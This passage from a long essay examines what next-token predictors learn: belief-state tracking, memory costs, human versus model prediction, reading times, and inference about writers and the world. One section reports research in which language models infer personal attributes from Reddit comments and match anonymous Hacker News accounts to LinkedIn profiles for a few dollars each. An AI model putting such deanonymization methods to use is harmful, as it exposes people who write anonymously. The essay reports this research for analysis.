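For some sources the gap is much larger and doesn't depend on how we count memory. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, use the example of an alarm on a machine with two regimes, which we can call calm and troubled. At each step the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in the calm regime and 0.9 in the troubled one, and then the machine switches regimes with probability 0.2. The source only needs to store its current regime, which takes one bit.

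An observer can't see the regime and has to keep a belief state, the probabilities of the two regimes given the alarms so far. Suppose the observer starts at 50% for each and then hears an alarm. An alarm is nine times as likely in the troubled regime, so the probability that the machine was troubled rises to 0.9. But the machine may have switched since. The probability that it is troubled at the next step is

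$$0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The probability that the alarm sounds next is then 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 0.69. If it doesn't sound, the probability that the machine is troubled falls to 0.34.

The general rule has the same two parts. Let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the new belief state is

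$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The top weighs every way the source could have produced $x$ and reached each state. The bottom is the total probability of $x$, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The earlier example of informed and misinformed writers was a special case in which the hidden state never changed.

After one, two and three alarms in a row, the probability that the machine is troubled is 0.740, 0.777 and 0.7815. With more alarms it keeps rising toward 0.7820 but never reaches it. Each of these pasts gives different odds for the next alarm, so each belongs to a different causal state. Predicting this source exactly therefore requires infinitely many causal states, although the source has only two hidden states. Riechers and Crutchfield write that this is typical of finite sources, and that finite generators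 can produce strictly more kinds of process than finite machines can predict exactly.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim in the sense that a source is in one state at a time, while its predictor has to track how likely every state is. But the predictor needs infinitely many states only if its probabilities must be exact. Feng and Meng show that 29 states, or 5 bits, are enough for an observer of the alarm if each predicted probability may be off by about 10% of its correct value. The same 29 states are enough for predictions any distance ahead, because rounding errors in the observer's belief fade as new observations arrive.

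The memory needed for prediction could still grow quickly with the number of hidden states. Recording which of 1,000 states a source is in takes about 10 bits. A belief about the source's state consists of 999 independent probabilities, and Feng and Meng's general method stores a rounded number for each. Their proof that memory of this order is necessary covers only sources with two hidden states, so a better method might need much less for a large source.

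### Belief states inside transformers

None of this guarantees that a trained network keeps track of beliefs. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do so. They call Sutskever's intuition about prediction and understanding natural but not formal. In their version, a predictor has to learn how the source works and infer its current state.

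The researchers trained a small transformer on the output of a source with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For this source, the beliefs produced by different token sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final internal activations to the correct belief. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, even though the network had been trained only on tokens.

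A flexible enough map might produce such a shape from anything, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle. With the correct pairing, the fractal appeared gradually during training, as the loss fell.

Another experiment tested whether the network keeps information that doesn't help predict the next token. The source repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where in the cycle it is, the first bit doesn't help it predict the second but does help it predict the third. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the source's state, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations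 closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). In this network, the beliefs could be read only from the activity of all layers combined.

The experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and did not show that the networks used the beliefs they represented. Later work addresses both points. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, could build these beliefs. It also notes that researchers had found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

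A natural source would have far too many states for a network to represent every combination separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent sources, each with three dimensions of hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A belief about all combinations varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five parts need only 10. The trained network used about 10, although nothing in the tokens marked the parts. When the parts depended on each other, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, networks still learned the separate beliefs first and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that interact. If human writing has many nearly independent parts, such as a writer's topic and mood, approximate beliefs about it could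 need far fewer dimensions than exact ones.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this work from toy networks to six openly available language models. The researchers gave each model 40 prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by a different hidden source. The model hadn't been trained on any of the sources, so it had to infer both how the source worked and its current state. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs, with the best $R^2$ for each model and source between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with a different one moved the model's predictions toward those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

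This is good evidence that the models use something close to a belief state, but their predictions were not especially good. On a typical source, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an observer who used only the last four letters or so. The researchers also picked sources with low entropy and distinctive geometry, and they caution that the models might represent some other feature from which the belief can be calculated.

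The evidence is weaker for text that reads like English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while nudging its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and the nudge moved to a neighboring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. An ideal observer that knew everything about the writing process could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. A linear map from the transformer's activity was correct 57.7% of the time, and predicted the observer's full belief about the direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. For a second transformer, trained on text in which the nudge jumped between directions at random, the $R^2$ was 0.41 on the same documents. The first transformer therefore mostly tracked how each direction affected the words, and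 to a lesser extent which direction was likely to come next.

### When generating takes more memory than answering

The ordering $C_g \le C_\mu$ applies to generators that may make hidden random choices, like the coin machine's decision to repeat. A language model makes no hidden choices, because every token it draws appears in the text. Feng and Meng found that generators like this, whose state is fixed by their visible output, can need more memory than an observer who only answers questions about the future.

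Suppose the answers, and the probability of every generated sequence, must be within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their correct values. For sources like the alarm, answering questions takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, no matter how far into the future the questions extend. Generating $T$ tokens takes on the order of $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits, because the generator makes a small error at every token and the errors add up. For a text a hundred times as long, each prediction must be about a hundred times as accurate to keep the total error the same.

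A generator with a private memory avoids this cost. It uses the approximate belief once, to draw a regime at random, and from then on it behaves exactly like the source. For the alarm with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Feng and Meng constructed the following machines:

| Task | Length | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the future | Any | 29 | 5 |
| Generating, with the state fixed by the output | 100 tokens | 257 | 9 |
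| Generating, with the state fixed by the output | 10,000 tokens | 3,139 | 12 |
| Generating, with a private hidden state | Any | 31 | 5 |

These are the sizes of machines that work, and smaller ones may exist. Feng and Meng prove that generating 10,000 tokens from the visible output takes at least 11 states. That is fewer than the 29 they use for answering questions, so their proof doesn't establish the gap at the lengths in the table. It does show that the memory needed for generating text this way keeps growing as the text gets longer, while the memory for answering questions doesn't.

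The two results are consistent because they concern different tasks. Ruebeck and colleagues compare exact prediction with exact generation, and allow the generator a hidden state that its output doesn't reveal. Feng and Meng allow errors, and their generator in effect predicts its own output repeatedly. They limit its total error, while an observer answering a question makes only one error.

How we measure error matters for language models too. Next-token loss is an average per token, so a longer text is allowed more total error. Feng and Meng show that the memory needed then no longer depends on length. A model can reach a low average loss without the extra memory, but long texts it generates may still suffer. Limiting total divergence to 0.1 nats over 10,000 tokens allows an average of 0.00001 nats per token, far below Chinchilla's quarter of a nat.

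The lower bound also covers language models that copy another model's text. It matters most for networks that compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. With $b$ bits of state, such a network can produce at most $2^b$ different next-token distributions at a given step. A standard transformer stores results for every earlier token, so its state and this limit both grow with the text.

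### Memory, computing time and intelligence

Memory is a poor measure of intelligence. The perfect predictor of the nearly fair coin needs more than twice the memory of the smallest generator, but it only has to remember the last toss. These theories also leave out computing time. Feng and Meng, for instance, count what a machine stores between tokens but not the work it does to turn that into an answer.

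Measures of memory can miss a large gap between predicting and generating, as Yudkowsky's hashes and prime factors show. Both examples rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a source picks a random string $X$ of 300 bits, prints $f(X)$ for a one-way function $f$ that gives every string a different result, and then prints $X$. Once $f(X)$ is printed, it determines the next 300 bits. At that point, the past and the future share 300 bits, the source has to remember 300 bits to finish, and a predictor can manage with 300 bits by remembering $f(X)$. All three measures of memory are equal, even though the source only has to compute $f$ once and the predictor has to reverse it.

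Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, prove that this is also an obstacle for generation. For any one-way function $f$, no efficient program that writes from left to right and carries forward only the visible text can produce $f(X)$ followed by $X$ with the right probabilities. A program that can insert tokens anywhere can do it easily, by writing $X$ first and then putting $f(X)$ in front. Arnon and colleagues credit Wu with the earlier case of a number followed by its prime factors. The writer's advantage is again a private state, because someone who has already chosen $X$ can keep it in mind while writing $f(X)$.

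The gap can also extend over a whole text. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, a predictor with unlimited computing power could test every seed against the bits seen so far. By the earlier bound on the extra loss from not knowing the author, it would lose at most 128 bits over the entire string. Any predictor running in a reasonable time would lose about a million. The exact optimum is far more capable than the source here, but approaching it would not lower a real network's loss.

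*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on computing can also make a predictor learn more than the source contains. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. The rules are only about cells, but patterns form that behave like objects, keeping their shape as they move across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computing power could run the rules for as many steps as necessary. One without enough computing power to do this predicts better if it learns what kinds of objects form and how they behave.

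Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this learned structure, which they call epiplexity. Roughly, it is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. They distinguish it from entropy, which for an observer with limited computing power includes pseudorandom bits that nobody can predict in practice. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on any particular new task.

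The Game of Life gives some support to the idea that a predictor can come to understand a source in ways the source doesn't require. But this extra understanding is useful because the predictor is limited, so the argument applies more to the networks people train than to the exact optimum. The Game of Life is also much simpler than a person. Human writers already think in terms of objects and their behavior, and the example doesn't show how much more a limited predictor of their writing would have to learn.

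## Whether models already predict text better than people do

If human ability limited next-token training, progress should have slowed once models predicted text as well as people do. Researchers can test whether models have reached that point by having people predict text too. For a long time, they expected people to do better. Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, asked what made humans so much more efficient than machines at estimating the entropy of a text. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney considered human-level text prediction equivalent to solving artificial intelligence.

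### Guessing and betting on letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. The subject kept guessing each character until they got it right. In one sample of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

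The number of guesses puts limits on the entropy. Imagine an identical twin of the subject, who would always make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the numbers, the twin could reconstruct the passage, taking the fifth guess wherever the number is 5. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and the text's entropy can't exceed theirs. If $q_i$ is the share of characters that took $i$ guesses, the entropy per character $H$ satisfies

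$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}$$

The upper bound holds for any guesser. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, though he believed, based on rough calculations, that it holds for people too. When the subject knew the preceding 100 or so characters, 80% of first guesses were right, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 for a random string of the same 27 symbols. Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable. Mahoney later simulated the game with computer models of known entropy and concluded that the true entropy was probably 1.1 bits per character or less.

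Counting guesses doesn't reveal how confident the guesser was, so in 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet instead. Each player divided their capital among the possible next characters, and the stake on the right one paid 27 times its value. If $b_i$ is the share a player staked on the character that came next, a starting capital of 1 grows after $n$ characters to $S_n = 27^n\, b_1 b_2\cdots b_n$. The player's average loss is then

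$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{b_i} \;=\; \log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

For example, a player who always bet half their capital on the right character would multiply it by 13.5 each time and have a loss of 1 bit.

Twelve people spent an average of five hours each betting on 75 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, with the whole book up to that point available to them. Their average loss was 1.59 bits per character, and the best player's was 1.29. Combining all twelve players' bets gave 1.25. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites that result as an improvement on Shannon's upper bound. A recurrent network that had adapted to the author's style later scored 1.31 on the same characters, just behind the best player.

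### People against language models

One widely cited comparison put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 against GPT-3's 20.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so a predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to its source and rejected it. Earlier researchers had got the figure by asking people to rate how human some sentences seemed, fitting a curve to the ratings of weak language models' output, and extending the curve far beyond those models.

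Shlegeris and colleagues then ran their own test. They paid 60 people to read random web text and guess the most likely next token, and showed them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player. In an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, 50 people scored 28% as a group and GPT-2 scored 36%.

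Predictions kept improving with model size. On a related collection, accuracy rose from 48% for GPT-Neo-125M to 58% for a model with 6 billion parameters, and perplexity fell from about 29 to 12. If human skill had been the limit, the smaller model would already have reached it and the larger one would not have done better.

Training rewards good probabilities, not just a correct top guess. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated them indirectly. Let $h(x)$ be the probability a person would give to token $x$ in some context, and let $y$ be the true next token. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

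$$\frac{1}{h(y)}=\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

A person's probability for the true token can therefore be calculated from how they compare it with every alternative. To avoid asking 50,000 questions, the researchers drew about ten alternatives per passage from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They then weighted each answer by the inverse of the probability that GPT-2 small gave the alternative, so that the tokens it rated most likely wouldn't count too much.

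In each round, a player saw a passage and two tokens, one real and one suggested by GPT-2, and chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first was real. A player who thought GPT-2's suggestions were indistinguishable from human text could reasonably answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about their own predictions. To prevent this, the researchers designed the scoring so that players did best by reporting their own relative odds for the two tokens. The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons covering 120 passages, and the resulting estimate of human perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's.

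This estimate is much less certain than the accuracy result. It assumes everyone has the same probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People also tend to give poorly calibrated probabilities, which raises their loss. But using so few alternatives favored the players, because it makes perplexity look lower than it is, by as much as half a bit of loss when the researchers tried the method on language models.

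Both experiments also required players to guess pieces of words, which people aren't used to doing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They aren't sure why, because this restriction removes awkward fragments but also many rare names, which models know better than people do. Practice made little difference over the time they tested. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and were right between 26% and 32% of the time. They spent about half a minute per token, whereas Cover and King's players averaged four minutes per character. A patient expert might do much better. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people could match the smaller models with enough practice, but not substantially larger ones.

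### How far the loss could still fall

Even if models predict text better than people do, they could be close to the optimum or far from it. Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off once a reader knew about 100 preceding characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) repeated the measurement with four language models and much longer contexts. On web text, the loss per character dropped below half a bit and was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, partly because the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty. Poetry was harder to predict, and the loss on it seemed to level off.

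The figure of half a bit can't be compared directly with Cover and King's 1.25 bits, because the texts differ. Zhong and colleagues, for example, measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, on fiction from Reddit. They found lower losses for children's stories and higher ones for modern poetry.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended the measurements to about 131,000 tokens, using 500 books and 500 scientific documents. The loss did not plateau for any of the four models they used. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss by an amount roughly proportional to $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is the length of the context before doubling and $\eta$ is between 0.27 and 0.38. A doubling therefore helps about 80% as much as the one before it. Shuffling the distant text in blocks made it less useful, so its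 order matters as well as its vocabulary. For computer code and formal proofs, by contrast, the benefit of doubling stayed level or rose over short distances before it began to fall.

If the pattern for prose continued forever, all further doublings combined would lower the loss by only three to five times as much as the latest doubling did. But the resulting loss would be the limit for a particular model, and the entropy could be well below it.

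The dispute about the optimum depends partly on the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve and is unknown. For example, people might have a loss of 1.25 bits per character on some text and a model a loss of 0.6. If the entropy is 0.55, the model has closed 93% of the gap between human loss and the entropy, and the loss-optimal predictor would be only slightly better than the model. If the entropy is 0.1, the model has closed 57% of the gap, and the optimum could require a lot of ability that neither people nor the model have. Yudkowsky's argument would matter much more in that case. Low entropy wouldn't prove that training can reach the optimum, though, since some of the remaining loss could be as hard to remove as the loss on an encrypted message.

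### Whether better predictors resemble readers

People read predictable words faster. Psychologists therefore use a model's surprisal, its loss on a given word, to estimate how long people will take to read that word. They first predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then measure how much adding surprisal improves the fit. If a lower loss made a model more like a human reader, surprisal from models with lower loss should improve the fit more.

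At first, language models that predicted text better also predicted human reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025) recount in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 on, which used larger models. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people reading stories, and the other from ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the next smaller one. The larger models underestimated reading times most for nouns and adjectives, and for names in particular.

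Oh and Schuler (2023) found that most models of contemporary size fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers now use. With more training, the models keep getting better at predicting text but fit reading times less well.

Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born will give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers won't expect it. Models can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, which readers often can't. Limiting a model's access to earlier words has improved the fit in several experiments. The passages used in the reading studies might also have been in the training data, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu,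 Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persists when researchers filter them out.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest another explanation, which is that reading times reflect simple statistics such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. Readers usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, which may be too short for the meaning of everything before it to have much influence. In data from 470 readers, these simple statistics matched reading times better than statistics about longer sequences did. The best-fitting language models were those whose predictions most resembled the simple statistics. If this explanation is right, reading times reflect only a shallow part of what readers predict, and a poor fit doesn't prove that a model's deeper predictions differ from theirs.

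The effect also depends on the text. Zhu and colleagues trained five models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Chinese text. Larger models fitted reading times better for a detective novel, but generally worse for news reports. For Wikipedia-style passages, the fit got worse at the largest sizes.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's answers for 3,085 unfinished sentences. At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence. Larger models generally ranked these answers more as people did, but when about 75% of people gave the same word, even the best-matching model typically gave it a probability of only about 25%. This isn't necessarily the model's mistake, because people asked to finish a sentence favor common words and words related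 in meaning to the earlier ones, so their answers can differ from what writers go on to write. If they do, a predictor that matched the answers exactly would have a higher loss on real text.

These results count against the idea that a system gets better at predicting text by becoming more like a human reader. Past a certain point, a system can lower its loss by remembering more than a reader can. The results don't refute the weaker faithful-imitator view, because they compare models with readers, and a faithful imitator copies writers.

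A model can beat people at the guessing game even if it understands the text less well. Suppose an article has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them depend on understanding its argument. A model's loss could be half a bit lower than an expert's on each of the other 990, because it knows more names and better estimates how often writers use each phrase, and ten bits higher on each of those ten. Its total loss would still be 395 bits lower. Shlegeris and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-2, which wrote less coherently than people even though it predicted text better. Human skill did not limit how well models could predict text, but a model can predict a doctor's case notes better than another doctor could and still know less medicine than either.

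## What predictors learn about writers and about the world

On the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's and Sutskever's arguments, a model must eventually understand both writers and the world better than people do if its loss keeps falling. Researchers have tested both kinds of knowledge more directly than loss measures them, by asking models to work out who wrote a text or what an experiment found. Many of these models were assistants, so training after the prediction stage could explain part of the results.

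### Inferring facts about a writer

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lives in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this maneuver.

To measure how well models make such inferences, the researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments and labeled up to eight attributes per person by hand, including age, sex, location, occupation and income, which took about 112 hours. Nine models had to guess the 1,066 labels that the researchers were fairly sure of. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of them, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. Model size seemed to help, as Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

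These scores can't show that a model is better than people, because the correct answers are the labelers' own judgments. A model that correctly inferred something the labelers had got wrong would lose a point. The labelers also had more information, since they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for difficult cases. They needed the forum's name for 51 labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone. When a second person labeled about a quarter of the data, the two labelers agreed on 222 (90%) of the 246 attributes that both were fairly sure of. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the labelers almost as often as they agreed with each other.

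Another of their tests took its answers from an independent source, a 2018 competition in which programs had to infer an author's gender from 100 tweets. The best program, which its developers had trained for the task on 3,000 authors, was right 82.2% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90.2%, without any training on the task. The comparison isn't exact because Staab and colleagues couldn't get the competition's final test set and used some of its training data instead. The test also has no human baseline.

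Inferring these attributes depends on knowing about the world as well as about writing. After a commercial tool removed every place name it could detect from the Reddit comments, GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time, down from 86%. Given no prose, just a few facts from a person's census record such as their occupation and where they lived, it predicted birthplace, income and sex almost as accurately as a program trained on about 100,000 such records.

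GPT-4 was an assistant answering a direct request. A base model can lower its loss by predicting Australian spelling in the writer's next sentence, without having to state where the writer lives. Training after pretraining probably didn't teach GPT-4 facts about Melbourne's traffic, but it may well have taught it to collect clues and reason from them to an answer.

### Identifying a writer

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also identify the person. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles that people had linked to from their own accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The task was then to match each profile to its owner's account among about 89,000, which takes about 16 bits of information if all the accounts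 are equally likely.

For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It represents each person by 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and looks for people who share rare ones. The new system uses language models to summarize each account, search for similar summaries, choose the best match from the top 100 and rate its confidence in that match. Because the system can decline to answer, the researchers required a given share of its answers to be correct and measured how many people it identified.

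| Method | People identified when 90% of answers are correct | People identified when 99% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Searching for similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Searching, then comparing candidates by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The models can use almost anything a person writes, while the older method is limited to a fixed list of attributes. The amount of evidence in the text still matters a great deal. In another test, the system matched people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit to their comments in more specialized ones. When 90% of its matches had to be correct, it identified 3.1% of people who mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

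These results are far better than the older method's, but it's unclear whether a person could match them, because Lermen and colleagues didn't give human investigators the same task. They think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the main change is the cost. In a separate experiment, a model with web search identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, with 90% of its answers correct, for $1 to $4 each. The researchers estimate that this could take a person hours. These users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts publicly may not be trying to stay anonymous.

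The system is also very different from a pure predictor. Its final comparisons used GPT-5.2, an assistant that reasons before it answers. Letting it reason for longer raised the share of people identified from 36% to 45% when 99% of answers had to be correct. The experiment shows that text often contains enough information to identify its writer, but not how much of that information a base model uses when it predicts the next token.

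### Estimating a chess player's strength

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied networks trained only to predict. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, started with no knowledge of the rules of chess. It learned to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games that people had played online, which contained moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

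Karvonen tested whether the network tracked the players' strength by fitting a linear classifier to its internal activity between turns 25 and 35. The classifier predicted whether White's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of classifier fitted to an untrained network was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the information is available even without training. Estimating the exact rating was harder, with an average error of 150 points using a trained network and 215 using an untrained one.

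A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the network's activity. Subtracting the average activity in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players gives a direction that represents skill. Karvonen added or subtracted this direction while the network played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. The table gives the larger network's win rate, counting a draw as half a win.

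| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Random opening moves make the players look weak, and the classifier labeled 99.4% of games that began this way as weak. The win rate was probably low because the network inferred weak players and continued as they would. The two-type predictor in the earlier example behaves the same way, where one wrong answer makes another more likely. Adding the skill direction restored about half of the lost performance with the same moves, which shows that a network can have more ability than its samples reveal.

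This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can lead a network to estimate a writer's ability and use the estimate. Karvonen had no human baseline, so the result doesn't show that the network judges players better than people do. A strong player who had seen 25 moves might easily tell a 1500-rated player from a 2100-rated one.

The evidence about writers therefore supports only part of the strong view. Models infer a lot from small clues, and they identify ordinary attributes almost as accurately as careful human readers and much faster. None of these experiments shows a base model inferring anything about writers that the best human readers couldn't infer from the same text.

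### Choosing the real result of an experiment

The case for knowledge above the human level is stronger for scientific results, where researchers have directly compared base models with experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the project changed the findings in 200 abstracts, for example by reversing an effect or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods unchanged and made other edits only where needed to keep the abstract coherent. The task is to pick the original from the two versions.

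Luo and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on both versions of an abstract and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice, so the test uses next-token probabilities directly rather than asking the model to pick. The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 experts, most of whom were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty. Guessing would score 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that abstract raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model in the main comparison beat the experts' average, including models with 7 billion parameters. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained for conversation.

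A model could also do well if the abstracts were in its training data, so the researchers checked for this in several ways. They compared how well each model predicted a passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shorten it. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorization by this measure, but the test abstracts didn't. Models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as preprints before training. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it too beat the experts.

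Most of the models' advantage came from connecting each result with the particular study that produced it, rather than from noticing that the altered findings read oddly. A model should be able to spot odd wording without the rest of the abstract, but the models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the altered results. They also did worse when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with ones from other papers in the same subfield.

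How difficult an abstract was for the models correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for the experts (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience results depends more on combining many weak signals from thousands of papers than on a chain of deductions. This would suit a system trained on far more papers than any person could read.

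*Beyond Human-Like Processing* tests how much this depends on reading as people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text with the tokens in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. They encounter a study's conclusions before its methods. This sounds like evidence against understanding, but the optimum gives a reason to expect it. The probability of a whole text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ can be written as a product in either direction:

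$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

An exact predictor would therefore choose the same abstract whether it processed the text forwards or backwards, although one direction may take more computation, as in Yudkowsky's example of the primes. The success of reversed models shows that a high score doesn't require reading in the human order, but it doesn't establish what the models have learned about the brain.

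BrainBench measures knowledge of what neuroscientists publish, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of the brain. If a journal rarely accepts studies that find no effect, a model that had learned this could reject an altered abstract reporting no effect without having learned anything about the neurons involved. Experts know about such habits too, but a model trained on most of the literature could learn them in much more detail. Choosing between two results is also easier than forecasting one from the methods alone. BrainBench is still the best evidence here that a predictor can exceed expert knowledge of some part of the world, at least as researchers report it.

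### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits accurately in the early 17th century, before Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets moving around a sun from 10 million simulated sequences, with the positions written as tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 and were significantly better than guessing that each planet would stay where it was. It could also generate long orbits accurately.

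Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training to output the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should need only a few examples to learn this. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

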